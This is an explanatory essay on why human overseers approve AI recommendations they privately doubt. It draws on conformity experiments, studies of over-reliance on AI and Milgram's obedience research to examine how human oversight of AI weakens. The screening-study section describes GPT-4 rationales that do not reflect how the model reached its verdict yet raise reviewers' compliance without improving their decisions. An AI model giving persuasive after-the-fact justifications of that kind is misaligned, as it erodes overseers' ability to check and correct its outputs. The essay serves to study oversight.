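# Why human overseers approve AI recommendations they privately doubt

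## What does it mean to approve an AI output one doubts?

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and have a person check the recommendation before it takes effect. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags a claimant for probable fraud because two addresses on file do not match, and a benefits officer opens the case. The officer thinks the flag is wrong, having seen the same mismatch before when a claimant moved house mid-month and one database was updated later than the other. The officer could reject the flag but confirms it, and the payments stop.

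The officer in this invented case is a reviewer (or overseer), a person with formal authority to approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Institutions rely on reviewers because a person may have information that the software lacks, and because the law requires them. The European Union's data protection regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, and its AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* points out that neither law spells out what adequate supervision is.

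*Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, sets out some conditions the AI Act lists for human oversight. Overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and to disregard or reverse its output, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The benefits officer could have all of this and still press confirm. The same paper warns that a clinician can turn from an independent evaluator into a "procedural confirmer", and Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that judgement can weaken even while a person keeps formal authority.

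### Four ways to approve a wrong output

A wrong flag can get past the officer by any of these routes:

- The officer did not look. Forty cases were waiting, and the officer confirmed them in a batch.
- The officer looked and missed the error, because the date of the move was on a page that the officer skimmed.
- The officer suspected an error, read the software's stated reasons, and came to believe that the flag was right.
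- The officer suspected an error, went on suspecting it, and confirmed the flag anyway.

Only the last of these is approval despite doubt, which means approving an AI output while still believing that it is probably wrong. An officer who confirms a flag while doubting it has done this even if the flag turns out to be sound. The distinction matters because the routes call for different remedies. A smaller caseload helps an officer who had no time to look, and a clearer file helps one who missed the date, but neither does much for an officer who has already found the mistake.

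Automation bias, the usual name for reviewers' errors, means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. The term doesn't distinguish reviewers who believe the output from those who approve it despite their doubts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, where someone follows incorrect advice, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Neither category specifies what the person believed. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, applies the term when a clinician accepts a suggestion that contradicts their own judgement, so its definition covers clinicians whether or not the suggestion changed their minds.

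*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists' ratings alone cannot show whether they stopped looking carefully, changed their minds, or kept their own view but were reluctant to contradict the product.

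### Saying and believing

Social psychologists ran into the same ambiguity in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male students matched a line with one of three others by length, answering aloud in turn. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they unanimously named a line that was plainly the wrong length, and the one real participant, seated near the end, answered after hearing nearly all of them. People doing this task alone erred less than 1% of the time. Under group pressure, the 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter never did.

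Asch's result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran a version with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. But the result is easy to exaggerate. *Manufacturing Pessimism* stresses that roughly two thirds of the answers in Asch's critical rounds were independent, and that some participants may have been unsure of the task rather than afraid of disapproval.

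Asch's interviews with his participants are more useful here than the headline rate. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) divided the people who gave way into three groups. A very few seemed not to notice that they had done so. Others decided that the group must be right and they must be wrong. The rest saw the lines clearly and did not think the group's judgement was better than theirs, but went along because they could not bear to stand out. One of these, the closest match to the benefits officer in the 1950s literature, said that the majority's answers had looked wrong throughout and that he had knowingly given wrong answers three or four times.

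A student who acts in line with what another source says while still disbelieving it shows public compliance. If he changed his mind and came to believe it, that would be private acceptance.

A second pair of terms describes why people follow a source. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955) defined informational influence as influence to accept information from another source as evidence about reality, and normative influence as influence to conform with another's expectations. Loosely, people follow a source either because they think it is right or because disagreeing feels improper or risky. Informational influence normally leads to acceptance, but normative influence can lead to compliance alone because, as Deutsch and Gerard observed, people can say things they disbelieve.

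Approval despite doubt is not always easy to distinguish from persuasion. One of Asch's students reported that his own choice often still looked best to him, but that he figured the others were right. Similarly, a reviewer may see a problem in the file but conclude that the software has probably detected something else. This reviewer has been persuaded, perhaps unwisely, and is not approving despite doubt, because he or she no longer believes that the output is probably wrong.

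Deutsch and Gerard also tried to separate the two influences experimentally. They gave 101 students Asch's task in two series, one with the lines in view and one from memory. Some students sat face to face with the experimenter's accomplices. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what were supposedly the other participants' answers. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction face to face and 5.92 behind partitions, so most of the effect remained when nobody could watch them. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the others' answers as evidence. Some pressure probably remained, because many students did not realise that their answers were anonymous. A third set, also behind partitions, were told that members of the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Their errors more than doubled, to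 12.47, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of these 15 students mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group.

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered influence from a machine. They wrote that someone whose eye disagrees with a trusted measuring instrument may well defer to it, but that one could hardly call this normative influence except in the most indirect sense. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that points the same way, in which 165 people were given moral dilemmas. Some answered on a video call after hearing accomplices give unanimous and unpopular answers. Others heard a synthetic voice that they took for an autonomous AI, either with or without a short justification. Everyone in these groups answered aloud and then filled in an individual form. The spoken and written answers differed in 56.15% of cases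 with human company, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none.

The AI that gave reasons moved people's answers about as far as the human majority did, apparently by convincing them. One participant who heard the AI without reasons explained the lack of pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

That is decent evidence that a machine on its own produces little public compliance, at least among strangers in a laboratory with nothing to lose. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly reports from earlier work that normative conformity is generally weaker towards robots than towards people, though it can grow when robots look or behave more like humans. Experiments by Liel and Zalmanson suggest that contradicting an AI can itself be uncomfortable. But the benefits officer reviewing a fraud flag also has a supervisor, an agency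 that bought the software, and colleagues who confirm most of what it produces. Deutsch and Gerard's definition allows the expectations to come from any person or group, so they could come from any of these. The pressure may come from an authority rather than from peers, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Venerina and colleagues did not include an employer in their design, so their low figures cannot rule out such pressure.

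### Why an approval rate cannot reveal doubt

An agency that wants to know how often its officers approve recommendations against their own judgement usually has only their overall approval rate. That rate combines all four routes and also includes cases where the officer agreed with a correct recommendation. Limiting it to recommendations later found to be wrong helps only a little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that agreement with a system does not distinguish people who relied on it from people who would have reached the same answer anyway.

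In an invented example, reviewers receive 100 AI recommendations, all of them wrong. Before seeing each recommendation, they privately record their own view of the case, and in 70 cases that view implies that the recommendation is wrong. They override 50 of those recommendations and approve the other 20. Asked again in private after approving, they now believe the AI in 12 of the 20 cases and still doubt it in 8. In the other 30 of the 100 cases, they made the same mistake as the AI from the start, so they approved the recommendation without ever doubting it.

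| View before seeing the recommendation | Decision | View afterwards | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's wrong answer | Approved | Still agreed | 30 |
| Disagreed | Overrode | Still disagreed | 50 |
| Disagreed | Approved | Now believed the AI | 12 |
| Disagreed | Approved | Still doubted the AI | 8 |

The agency's log shows 50 approvals in 100 cases. Reviewers approved despite doubt in only 8 cases, which is 16% of the approvals and about 11% of the cases in which they began by disagreeing. The log would look the same if the AI had persuaded reviewers in all 20 of the cases where they switched from disagreeing to approving, or in none. The agency would be badly wrong to attribute all 50 approvals to cowardice or all 50 to carelessness.

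*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers must measure people's decisions both before and after they see the AI's advice to distinguish reliance from outcomes that would have occurred anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately and found that 20 had participants decide, see the advice, then decide again. The resulting schemes classify each case by whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were correct. A case in which someone decides correctly, sees wrong advice and then decides incorrectly counts as over-reliance or "incorrect AI reliance", depending on the scheme.

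In the example, that label covers all 20 switched cases. The schemes don't record what the person believes at the end, so they count the 12 and the 8 together. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that in many real settings people see the AI's recommendation at the outset and never record an independent decision, so the first column of the table is missing as well as the third.

### Asking changes the answer

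The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for their own view before they see the recommendation. But this may change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it.

In some versions of Deutsch and Gerard's partitioned set-up, students wrote down their own judgement of the lines before learning what the others had supposedly chosen. When they wrote it on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, their average number of errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. When they wrote it on a toy pad and wiped it clean after each round, the average was 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with paper felt as though others could see what they had written. They thought even the pad helped because it kept students from misremembering their first impression and made that impression less tentative. Asch had noticed that many of his participants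 made a point of deciding before the first person spoke, and he believed this strengthened their independence considerably.

If recording a first view has a similar effect on people who review AI outputs, then studies that begin by asking for one will understate how often reviewers give way in workplaces that never ask. It is hard to guess by how much, because the students were resisting what they believed were their peers' answers about the length of a line, whereas a caseworker would be committing to a much vaguer first impression of a fraud file.

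Asking reviewers about their doubts only afterwards can also give unreliable answers. Asch asked 58 participants how often they had gone along with the others against their own first choice. On average they underestimated the number by four, and the more often a person had yielded, the larger the gap. Asch attributed most of this to unwillingness to admit an unpleasant fact. A reviewer with the same reluctance would claim to have been convinced, so in the example some of the 8 would be counted among the 12. If the error has already come to light, reviewers are instead tempted to say they had doubts all along, because that is now the flattering answer.

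Researchers can partly get around this. They can ask a random half of the reviewers for a first judgement and compare how often the two halves override the AI, which measures the effect of asking. They can also give the same cases to other reviewers without AI advice, to estimate how many of the errors people would have spotted unaided. Both methods yield rates for a group, but to learn whether a particular approval concealed a doubt, somebody has to ask the reviewer soon after the decision, and the reviewer has to trust that the answer will stay private. That trust is difficult to create. When Asch let 14 participants write their answers instead of announcing them, errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual level, but 13 of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

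## Do people follow an AI they know to be wrong?

Asch chose lines for his experiment because nobody with normal eyesight could honestly misjudge their lengths. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, applied the same idea to AI. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers (people paid to do small online tasks) classified simple images with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. People could do these tasks perfectly without help, but a substantial share of the workers followed the wrong recommendations.

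*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), an earlier version with three studies and 1,085 people, found that workers followed clearly wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Because these are shares of tasks, a rate of 20% could mean that every worker followed wrong recommendations on one task in five, or that a fifth of workers followed them every time. Workers were also more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an algorithm than the same recommendation from humans. Liel and Zalmanson had seen early signs of this in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), which compared algorithmic advice with advice that supposedly came from a crowd.

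### Mistakes in plain sight

The case that the workers knew their answers were wrong rests on an inference from how people perform alone. They get these images right without the AI, so anyone who gets one wrong after seeing its advice probably saw the right answer too. But crowd-workers earn more by working faster, and the fastest way to finish a batch is to accept the AI's suggestions without looking at the images. Some workers may have done that, and others may have looked and then doubted what they saw, as some of Asch's students did.

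Earlier research attributed over-reliance on AI to confidence in the AI or to a wish to save attention. Liel and Zalmanson argue that neither explanation is enough, and they add normative pressure, which they trace to the legitimacy that algorithms acquire in workplaces and other social structures. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI and found that it partly mediated the over-reliance, meaning that it accounted statistically for some, but not all, of the workers' tendency to follow wrong advice.

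This is some of the best evidence that people approve AI outputs they disbelieve, but discomfort is an ambiguous measure. A worker may be uncomfortable because they are sure of the answer and feel awkward about contradicting the AI, or because they have begun to wonder whether the AI noticed something and are on the way to being persuaded.

The workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. This is hard to explain if they firmly believed the AI, but it fits both of the other explanations. With more at stake, someone who had been approving recommendations without checking them would start to check, and someone who had been avoiding an awkward disagreement would have a good reason to face it. Franzen and Mader's participants likewise made fewer errors when they were paid for correct answers.

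This also conflicts with the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, in which participants heard an AI, answered aloud, and then gave almost the same answers in writing. If contradicting a machine is uncomfortable, more of them should have gone back to their own view on paper. The results may differ because crowd-workers have a client to please, who sets the task, supplies the AI's recommendations and decides whether to accept the work. Venerina's participants, who discussed moral dilemmas with a synthetic voice, had no such client. This is a guess, but it fits Liel and Zalmanson's idea that the pressure comes from the structure around the algorithm.

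Professionals also leave visible AI errors partly uncorrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each check a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise in a suitable subject. A list showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. For 677 teachers, four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the other 662, only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

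Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be 3 points out in either scenario. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were on average 1.39 points out if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, which gives the paper's headline figure of 22%.

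When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.94 points for a colleague and 1.82 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval is wide, from about 0.63 points in the AI's favour to 0.41 against it, so this result alone does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed between lenient and harsh suggestions.

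The AI label mattered less than the 22% figure suggests. Teachers who believed that a colleague had set the harsh mark still settled nearly 1.4 points from a fair mark, which they could have found by counting to four. Attributing the harsh mark to an AI added only two or three tenths of a point to that gap. Most of the failure to correct the mark had nothing to do with AI, and a simpler explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

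It is also unclear whether these teachers doubted the marks they gave. They could find the right mark using the checklist, but nobody recorded what mark they would have given before they saw the 5. The survey was anonymous and asked what mark the exercise deserved, and the teachers had no supervisor to please, so a teacher who entered 6 may well have thought 6 was about right. Private doubt can only be inferred here, as with the crowd-workers, and the evidence for it is weaker.

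After entering a mark, the teachers rated whoever had supposedly suggested the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues report that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. They estimated the two shares separately, and the ratings overlap, so the total exceeds 100%. On their account, teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable for its decisions.

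The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its explanation, perceived competence, requires teachers to have rated the AI as more able than the colleague when the mark was harsh. Elsewhere, Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou also said that the AI was rated lower for fairness, competence and accountability. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so some of them may have been justifying their choice. Perceived competence may still be the right explanation, but this analysis does not establish it.

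Megalokonomou told Dolan that the gap between what teachers said about AI and what they did was the most surprising finding. On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. Individual teachers' views varied widely, so these averages don't show that teachers followed a system they distrusted, which would be close to approval despite doubt. The teachers who deferred to the AI could largely have been the ones who trusted it. The subgroup results slightly support this explanation, since the AI label had a clear effect among teachers who rated themselves as good with technology and little among the rest, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons.

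### Persuasion and guesswork

Reviewers often have no checklist and no obvious right answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied people in that position in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Unlike the two experiments above, theirs recorded what people thought before hearing the AI's advice, and how sure they felt before and after it.

Participants played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot gave its own view, participants answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It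 could not actually process the photographs, and it disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of whether they were right.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. They reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people took part online and reversed their answer in 67.3% of such cases. With these reversals, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

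Much of this switching looks like ordinary informational influence, in which people treat another's view as evidence. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its view in a text box and in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, so any social pressure from a humanlike robot made little difference. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent.

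The confidence ratings complicate this. The table shows the averages for cases where the robot disagreed.

| Experiment | Response to the robot | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kept own answer | 66 | 56 |
| First | Switched to the robot's answer | 49 | 48 |
| Second | Kept own answer | 67 | 59 |
| Second | Switched to the robot's answer | 50 | 54 |

The people who switched were no surer of their new answer than of their old one, or only slightly surer, which suggests that the robot hadn't convinced them. Most of them seem to have had little idea which answer was right, so they weren't knowingly giving wrong ones. Someone who is close to guessing can sensibly let a partner decide if the partner knows something. The averages could still hide a few people who switched against their own judgement.

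The first experiment may include a few such cases. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification of the target 58.3% of the time, but they acted against their original identification 61.9% of the time. So at least a few times, a participant told the robot they were sticking to their view and then did what it advised. The robot had repeated its objection in between, which may have changed their minds, and some may have preferred not to fire. The second experiment showed no such difference.

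An AI can also persuade people by giving reasons. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects. They asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 real entries to a global health competition were good enough for the next round. The screeners made some decisions without AI and others with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, shown either alone or with a written rationale.

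Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria, but screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often with a rationale when the criterion called for personal judgement. Experts were as susceptible as the volunteers. Lane and colleagues note that a language model writes its rationale by the same process as its verdict, so the rationale is a plausible story that fits the verdict and doesn't show how the model reached it.

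A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI help were 19% more likely than unaided ones to agree with the AI's recommendations. Screeners who also saw the AI's rationales complied more than those who saw only its recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

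The 2025 analysis found that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In Wright's account, the rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have let through, because they read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a milder result from a large experiment, in which explanations written by a language model somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but did not substantially change their accuracy.

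The screening results cover only verdicts, so they don't show whether screeners privately doubted the AI. If Wright's account is right, most of the extra compliance came from people who either believed the rationale or stopped looking. In the mouse-tracking data, though, when the AI recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override it. Lane and colleagues suggest that the clicking may reflect scepticism, or a search for material to justify contradicting the AI. If screeners were searching for justification, then disagreeing takes extra work, and a screener who disagrees but is short of time has a reason to let the recommendation stand.

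### Why other studies find that people ignore good advice

Plenty of research suggests that people instead avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015, and the term now often covers any reluctance to use good algorithmic advice.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists put too little weight on AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, whereas contextual information about the case did. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as independent, although the two can share the same errors.

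This seems to contradict the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong ratings misled even very experienced radiologists. But the same habit can produce both results. Suppose that a reviewer settles on an answer somewhere between their own estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = own estimate + *w* × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. A reviewer who estimates 8, sees an AI estimate of 5 and uses a weight of 0.4 ends up at 6.8. Researchers would label this same behavior differently depending on the true value. If the truth is 8, the reviewer has moved 1.2 points away from it by following the AI, which they would call over-reliance. If the truth is 5, the reviewer is still 1.8 points off, which they would call algorithm aversion.

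The best weight to give the AI depends on who is usually more accurate. If the reviewer and the AI make independent errors with no consistent bias, and the AI's are typically half as large, a weight of 0.8 minimizes the average squared error. A reviewer who uses 0.4 then relies too little on the AI overall. But whenever the AI was wrong, a reviewer who used 0.8 would do even worse, ending at 5.6 in the example instead of 6.8. So an experiment that looks only at wrong recommendations can't show that people rely on AI too much in general. It can show a mistake when people had the answer in front of them, as the Greek teachers did, because they should then have given the AI no weight.

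Overconfidence can also look like aversion to algorithms. Bogert notes in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that most research compares an algorithm's advice with the person's own belief, which people tend to overrate. A doctor who ignores a good algorithm might ignore a good colleague just as readily. Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving people identical advice under different labels. Liel and Zalmanson did this, as did Goulas and colleagues, and neither experiment found aversion to the AI label itself. The crowd-workers followed the algorithm more than they followed humans, and the teachers did so when the mark was harsh.

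*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish primary care physicians diagnosed and treated hypothetical urinary infections, then received a test result and decided again. Some physicians believed the result was an AI prediction and others believed it came from a dipstick test of the kind they commonly use, although the stated accuracy was the same. The experiment can show who changed their decision and whether the AI label mattered, but a changed decision alone does not show whether the physician believed in it.

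People openly resist AI advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with its advice gave their own reasons. Many of the Greek teachers raised similar objections in their written comments, such as that an AI can't take a child's illness or home life into account. The teachers' marks suggest, however, that stated distrust is a poor guide to behaviour. People also don't reliably keep AI out of subjective matters, since the rationales influenced the innovation screeners most on those.

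Confidence better predicts who will resist. In both robot experiments, people who resisted the robot had started about 17 points more confident than those who switched. This is reassuring only if confident people are usually right. Radiologists who trust their own reading over a more accurate AI prediction will resist when the AI is right.

People also need to see an algorithm fail before they can react to its failures. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether the robot had been right, the Greek teachers saw a single mark, and the first ten ratings in the mammogram experiment were correct by design. The benefits officer who has seen the fraud software make mistakes with mismatched addresses should be more willing than most of these participants to override it, unless something about the job discourages overriding.

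## What did the obedience experiments find, and what explains them?

The benefits officer knows that the fraud software makes mistakes, but also answers to a boss. The best-known evidence on what people will do for someone in charge, even when they think it is wrong, comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an early version with 40 men, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers.

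Each man came to a laboratory at Yale University for what he thought was a study of memory. He met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer but worked for Milgram. The participant and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who would be the learner, but both slips were marked "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that its shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage.

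The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The teacher felt one real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never received any. The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. The learner followed a script and gave about three wrong answers for every right one. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one switch higher than the last.

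At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him. Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four scripted prods, using each one only if the one before had failed:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
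2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the experimenter's fourth prod to continue, the session ended. The men kept their $4.50 whatever they did, and Milgram pointed out that they would have lost nothing by disobeying.

Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. The other 14 refused to continue at some point between 300 and 375 volts. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would reach 450 volts.

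Many of the men who obeyed were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling and stuttering. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but continued to the end. Milgram concluded that participants were often acting against their own values. They resemble the officer who confirms a flag while doubting it, although the officer doubts whether an output is correct and Milgram's participants doubted whether an act was right.

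### How far obedience depended on the set-up

Milgram's famous 65% obedience rate is one result among many. He ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Across these, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed. The table shows 12 of the versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
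| Another teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Standard version, with the learner's cries audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and puts another volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Dingy office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
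| Experimenter leaves and the participant carries on alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and another volunteer, not in charge, suggests shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Three teachers each propose a level and the lowest counts | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

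Obedience also fell as Milgram moved the learner closer to the teacher.

Each version of the experiment had so few participants that moderate differences in obedience between versions mean little. Milgram ran one version twice, with different actors as the experimenter and the learner, and obedience was 65% the first time and 50% the second. The common claim that people obeyed less once Milgram left Yale's prestigious campus is based on a gap of about the same size.

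The effect of refusing peers is far too large to dismiss in this way. In that version, the participant was one of three teachers, and the other two were Milgram's accomplices. When the accomplices defied the experimenter, he urged the participant to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants went on to the final shock. Accomplices who pushed participants to obey had much less effect, raising obedience by 10 percentage points over the standard version. Perhaps many participants already wanted to stop and only needed somebody to show them that they could.

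Haslam and colleagues estimated how each feature of a version changed the odds of full obedience (the number who obeyed divided by the number who didn't) with the other features held constant. In their model, having two peers who refused cut the odds by a factor of about 12, letting participants choose the shock level by a factor of about 16, and taking the experimenter out of the room by a factor of about 3. Conflicting orders and having a friend or relative as the learner also reduced obedience. Unexpectedly, putting an ordinary volunteer in charge seemed to raise obedience, which Haslam and colleagues suspect is a side effect of overlapping variables.

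Several of these features, including the refusing peers, appear in only one version, so for them the model adds little to the raw comparison. In the model, features on the experimenter's side and features on the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well, so an explanation that considers only the experimenter or only the learner leaves out a good deal.

### Would people still obey?

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, so researchers now stop it early. The psychologist Jerry Burger chose the stopping point using a version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner protests aloud. Künstler (2024) explains in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception* that only one of its 40 participants stopped before 150 volts, and six stopped immediately after. Of the 33 who went further, 26 (79%) continued to the end. Someone's behaviour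 at 150 volts is therefore a good guide to what they would do at 450.

FORRT's teaching text *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70% of participants in Burger's 2009 partial replication were willing to continue at the point where he stopped the experiment, compared with 82.5% (33 of 40) at the same point in Milgram's version. If 79% of Burger's willing participants had gone on to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts. That is a little below Milgram's figure, but with samples this small, the difference is not evidence that people have become more defiant.

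A Polish replication found an even higher rate. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that 36 of 40 people (90%) in the standard version of their experiment pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts, even though the researchers had told them at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment. But to spare participants stress, Grzyb and Dolinski removed the learner's last cry, a demand to be let out. Six of the seven people who stopped early in Milgram's version stopped at this point, so the Polish figure would probably have been lower if the cry had been kept.

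### Did participants hand over responsibility?

Why people obeyed matters when designing a reviewer's job. A reviewer who feels that someone else is responsible may doubt a recommendation but do nothing about it. One who believes strongly in the organisation's mission may decide that the doubt is unimportant. A reviewer who dreads an argument may be sure the recommendation is wrong and need only a way to refuse it without a confrontation.

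Milgram's own explanation, the first of these, was that people under an authority can enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as the instrument of someone else's will and leave the responsibility with that person. This fits the version in which another teacher pressed the switches and 92.5% of participants kept reading out the questions. It also fits the version in which nobody gave orders about the voltage and only one person went to the maximum. The men's distress is harder to interpret. They may have seen themselves as instruments and still been unhappy, but people who had truly handed over the responsibility might have been calmer.

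Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide 100% of the responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had disobeyed saw themselves as mainly responsible, whereas those who had obeyed to the end assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. Milgram's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the obedient participants still accepted a large share of the responsibility. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that these participants may have felt less responsible while giving the shocks and begun to blame themselves once they had finished. That is possible, but it also means that these ratings can do little to support the theory.

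The fourth prod has caused a longer dispute because it is the only one that is unmistakably an order. Burger and colleagues analysed the prods in 2011 and found that nobody who heard the fourth one continued the shocks. The prods that worked were the requests and the appeals to the experiment. Künstler also mentions a participant in Milgram's most intense version who gave every shock without any prod. Critics of Milgram take these findings to show that the experiments were never about obeying orders.

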